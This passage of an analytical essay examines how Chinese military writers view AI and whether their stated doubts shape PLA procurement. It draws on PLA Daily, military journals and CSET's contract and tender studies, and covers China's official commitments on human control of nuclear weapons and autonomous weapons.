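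Lim connects the message to Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim argues that Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he does not trust, while PLA Daily is calling experienced commanders irreplaceable. PLA Daily was already printing the message in 2018, so the purge can't be its origin.

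### How the newspaper and the journals compare

PLA Daily and the journals are about equally optimistic about AI, though a journal author sometimes goes further. Syzov (Сизов, 2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, reports on an article in *China Military Science*, a leading defense journal, by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. This doesn't necessarily contradict PLA Daily's position, because a commander could approve an operation and leave the rapid decisions within it to machines.

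Writers in both kinds of publication fear losing control of AI, but they disagree about how much control people need. Most writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample want humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level. Some would let weapons find and strike targets on their own once a human has assigned the mission, and a minority expect machines to replace humans entirely because war will become too fast and complex. Several in the majority appeal to the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars, so their insistence on human control rests partly on doctrine and less on close study of how AI fails.

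PLA Daily and the journals both discuss escalation as well. Rong and Hu's article and the warnings that Takagi found show that military writers raise the subject with the troops as well as with the diplomats and scholars who read foreign policy journals. But one writer whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite said on the PLA's news website that AI would strengthen the ability to strike first, and called that ability the "eternal winning mechanism." Rong and Hu describe the same advantage as a cause of war.

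PLA Daily and the journals differ most on the PLA's own weaknesses. The journal articles Bresnick studied name particular faults, such as paper records and slow data links. Wang and colleagues similarly found that most of the PLA's public discussions do not mention the problems poor data transmission might cause, while many military journal articles call for better communication between drones, sensors and different branches of the force.

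PLA Daily's writers admit weakness indirectly, by recommending a remedy. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that in 2019 authors from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote a series on military data for the newspaper. In the first article they called for waking up the "sleeping" data, and in later ones they asked for shared databases and better checks on whether data is authentic. These requests imply that the PLA did not already have these things. The authors do not say which units keep bad records or what went wrong as a result.

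### What editorial review adds and takes away

Lim argues that PLA Daily is the more authoritative source. Nothing appears in it without the PLA's authorization, so a claim it has printed for years shows what the PLA has publicly committed itself to. A journal article can't show that, even if its author is well informed. The newspaper also reaches far more of the force than the journals do. Wang and colleagues call it a primary means of communicating with the whole PLA, and Chinese news agencies and other newspapers reprint many of its articles on AI.

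In the same review, Wang and colleagues suggest that news and opinion pieces stay closer to party positions than academic studies do, and may deliberately leave out weaknesses that the party finds inconvenient. A warning can also serve a diplomatic purpose. Xie (谢, 2026), of the Academy of Military Sciences, published *聚焦第十三届北京香山论坛｜推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* in PLA Daily before the Xiangshan Forum, an international defense meeting in Beijing. Xie warns in one sentence that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgment and that autonomous systems out of control could escalate a conflict, but spends much of the rest praising China's proposals for governing AI. Xie may well believe the warning, but it also helps to present China as a responsible power.

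PLA Daily is therefore a better guide than the journals to what the military wants its troops to think about AI, but a worse guide to what is going wrong. Lim's caution about silence also applies here. If PLA Daily doesn't mention slow data links, the PLA may still be well aware of them, because its engineers describe the problem in journals.

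## Whether stated doubts restrain what the PLA buys

CSET's procurement studies contain little sign that the experts' doubts restrain the PLA. The PLA asks for AI in every domain of warfare, and many of its requests address practical problems that Chinese experts describe, such as poor sensors and scattered data. CSET describes no requests for ways to explain what military AI does or to keep a person in control of it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because procurement records are much better at showing what the PLA wants than where it is holding back.

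### What procurement records can prove

Fedasiuk and colleagues published CSET's first large study of PLA purchases, *Harnessed Lightning*, in October 2021. CSET published a study of contract awards in September 2025, and Probasco and colleagues published their study of requests for proposal in February 2026.

| Study | Period | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | April to November 2020 | 343 AI-related contract awards, out of 18,354 public ones |
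| CSET (2025) | January 2023 to December 2024 | 2,857 AI-related contract awards |
| Probasco and colleagues | January 2023 to December 2024 | More than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal |

A request for proposal often gives a budget and a deadline, but neither a request nor a contract award shows that the product worked or that any unit uses it. If the navy asked for software that recognizes submarines by their sound, a company could win the contract and deliver a program that does well on recordings but fails at sea. The public record would look the same as if the program had worked.

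The number of requests is also hard to interpret. The collection includes early notices of intent to buy as well as open tenders, so a single purchase may appear in more than one document. Probasco and colleagues define "AI-related" broadly enough to include data storage and virtual reality. They used a language model to translate the documents and help sort them, then reviewed a large subset by hand. They did not count requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so their study does not show what share of the 9,000 requests concerns weapons.

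If a commander distrusts an autonomous weapon and decides not to ask for one, there is no procurement notice to show it, so restraint is harder to see than ambition. The best available test is whether the PLA asks for safeguards along with the AI it does want.

### Purchases in 2020

To find AI purchases, Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the 18,354 public awards for 14 keywords, such as "algorithm" and "unmanned," and found 523 contracts. They removed 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as those for automatic drilling equipment, and kept 343, or 1.9 percent of the total. State-owned defense companies and research institutes had awarded most of the 18,354 contracts. AI made up 5 percent of the contracts awarded by the PLA's own service branches.

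Intelligent and autonomous vehicles made up the largest group, with 121 contracts, followed by intelligence and reconnaissance with 63. Only 15 concerned command and 14 concerned target recognition. These categories are rough. When the researchers checked their labels with an AI research assistant, it agreed with 62 percent of them, even after the researchers had revised some.

CSET estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, or roughly 1.9 percent of its $86 billion equipment budget. It treated this as a minimum because the most expensive projects are probably secret. However, the 1.9 percent is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of their value, and the AI contracts with a published price averaged only $240,000. If the PLA's other contracts are larger on average, the true figure could be lower than $1.6 billion.

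*Harnessed Lightning* also compares what officers wrote with what laboratories were building. In 2021, responding to reports that a Turkish drone had attacked a person in Libya without human direction, three PLA researchers wrote that fully autonomous weapons lack moral responsibility and seriously challenge international humanitarian law. Meanwhile, PLA-affiliated laboratories were working on AI for target recognition and fire control, which such weapons need. Target recognition does not make a weapon autonomous, since a person can still decide whether to fire. Fedasiuk and colleagues nevertheless concluded that concerns about misuse "seem to take a back seat to the needs of the state."

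### Requests in 2023 and 2024

Probasco and colleagues found requests of many kinds, most with small budgets and many with deadlines of three to six months:

- **Command.** The PLA wanted software that would predict social unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data. It also wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.
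- **Sensing and targeting.** It asked for ways to combine data from satellites, drones and thermal cameras, to spot camouflaged people, and to assess structural damage from drone photographs.
- **Ships and submarines.** It wanted to track ships by merging data from several kinds of sensor, to recognize submarines in sonar recordings, and to make three-dimensional images of small underwater targets.
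- **Satellites.** It asked for algorithms that would work out a satellite's orbit, detect anomalies in it, and let satellites in low orbits observe others in higher ones.
- **Deepfakes,** which are realistic fake images, video or audio. One system would collect material in at least ten languages, build a searchable library from it, and swap faces from the library into videos. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

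The satellite requests are the most ambiguous. They are shorter than the others, and some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital calculations. The Chinese word 目标 can mean either a military target or an object being observed, so a request for 目标检测 (target or object detection) in space could be part of a plan to attack satellites or a way to track them.

### Requests for safeguards

Probasco and colleagues describe no requests for explainable military AI, tests of its reliability, or ways to keep it under human control. The closest requests concern accuracy or security. The PLA wanted surveillance cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. It asked for four deepfake detection models and three datasets for testing detectors, but these were meant to catch fakes. It also wanted better network defenses, which the researchers link to Chinese scholars' worries about cybersecurity.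 Some requests were for displays of network traffic that would help human operators notice problems, but those operators would be maintaining networks rather than supervising weapons.

Two of the 2020 contracts look more relevant than they are. The PLA's Academy of Military Sciences bought an automated platform for testing code, but Fedasiuk and colleagues classed it as maintenance and logistics. A space launch center bought an "autonomous and controllable" change to its software management system. That phrase probably translates 自主可控, a common Chinese term for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, in which case it does not concern human control of AI.

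The PLA may have made such requests without their appearing in the 2026 study. The study covers command, sensing, communications and related work, but leaves out most robots and autonomous vehicles, for which a means of stopping the machine would matter most. It also describes themes and examples instead of publishing the documents, and testing requirements may appear in technical annexes or secret contracts. But Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, had already written a report on Chinese doubts about trustworthy AI, and he would probably have noticed if the PLA had often asked for safeguards.

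### The case that ambition prevails

The strongest evidence of the PLA's ambition is how many different things it is trying at once. Cole McFaul, who worked on both of the later studies, told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the sheer ambition of what they're trying to do is surprising," according to CSET. *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, reports that the PLA had already invested heavily in AI-enabled drones and swarming before the war in Ukraine. PLA Daily has since called for faster adoption.

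The pace of buying may also have increased. CSET found about 43 AI-related awards a month in 2020 and about 119 a month in 2023 and 2024. But it used different methods to identify the awards, which could explain some or all of the increase.

Some of the PLA's weaknesses also give it a reason to buy AI. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA does not trust its officers' decision-making and may want software to compensate. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research organization, adds that continuing corruption among senior officers could prompt the leadership to seek AI-enabled command as protection against disloyalty. This is worrying because an inexperienced officer is less likely to notice when the software is wrong, and a leadership that buys AI because it distrusts its officers may be reluctant to let them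 overrule the software.

### The case that the doubts matter

The PLA's procurement reflects some of the complaints in Chinese military journals. The experts Bresnick studied wrote about poor data, sensors and communications, and the PLA later asked for data fusion, clearer sensor readings and more robust networks. This suggests that the experts were describing needs the PLA recognized, though it doesn't prove that anyone in procurement read the journals, since both groups could have been responding to the same problems.

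The PLA also buys cautiously in some ways. Small contracts with short deadlines are a sensible way to buy technology that may not work, and Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may have low expectations for each project. Many of the requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. In 2020, the few command projects described in enough detail to judge seemed designed mainly to support human decisions, not replace them.

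Progress has also been slower than the more optimistic articles suggest. CNAS, a Washington think tank, judged in February 2024 that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. NBR reports that unreliable systems and a lack of trustworthy data and talent are seen as significant obstacles to using AI in command.

But a military with no moral or strategic doubts would also start with small trials and struggle to build reliable systems. The record therefore suggests only that doubts about whether AI will work shape what the PLA buys, often by leading it to spend money on fixing the problems they identify. Doubts about whether AI is safe to use have had no visible effect on its purchases.

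### Whether CSET changed its mind

In 2024, Bresnick mostly emphasized obstacles. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* that December that China was investing heavily but still faced significant challenges, and CSET's *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024) summarizes that essay. He makes a similar case in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, an undated essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, which mentions China's dependence on foreign chips, doubts about its technical workforce, and centralized decision-making that might prevent the PLA from making good use of decision software. He wanted Americans to "right-size the threat."

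In March 2026, Bresnick returned to *Foreign Affairs* with *China's AI Arsenal*, a more urgent article written with Probasco and McFaul. They draw on procurement requests from the previous three years and argue that "the PLA is delivering." They call on the United States to build prototypes more urgently and use successful systems more widely. They also warn that the PLA could misread military and diplomatic signals if it relies too heavily on decision software.

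Mostly the evidence and emphasis have changed. The 2026 article still says that the PLA lacks combat experience and many of the datasets it needs, and that integrating AI into operations will be difficult. The worry about officers goes back at least to Bresnick's December 2024 essay, which Probasco and colleagues cite. CSET's policy advice has also been fairly consistent. Fedasiuk recommended limiting the PLA's access to advanced chips in 2020, and CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) argues for this again, using evidence from the procurement documents.

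"Delivering" is a stronger word than the published evidence supports. The article's examples are drone swarms that the PLA is developing and robots that it has asked companies to build. A month earlier, the same three researchers had written that they could not tell from their documents how far the PLA was succeeding in adopting the technology. They have good evidence that the PLA is trying harder and more widely than a reader would conclude from the journals alone, but much less evidence of what it has in service.

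### China's official commitments

China's government has publicly endorsed some of the same caution. On November 16, 2024, Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, where they affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement matches the fear in the journals that nobody could explain the output of an algorithm in nuclear command. But it is a political statement with no means of verification, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a commander could comply with it and still rely on AI to judge whether an attack was under way.

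Probasco and colleagues describe no request for AI in nuclear command, which is consistent with the Lima statement. But the PLA would almost certainly keep such purchases secret, so this is only weak evidence that the statement restrains what it buys.

China has been less willing to join broader agreements. It endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at an international summit in The Hague in February 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, it did not endorse a more detailed text that called for human control over both nuclear decisions and the actions that inform them. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not. Staying out leaves the PLA with fewer public commitments to follow, though it does not show that China rejects human control.

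China's position on lethal autonomous weapons allows it to support a ban without giving up much. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that are impossible to stop once started, so it would exclude a drone that could find and kill people on its own if an operator could call the drone back. Fedasiuk and colleagues conclude from this definition and from Chinese research on target recognition that the PLA may yet develop weapons that autonomously detect and attack people.
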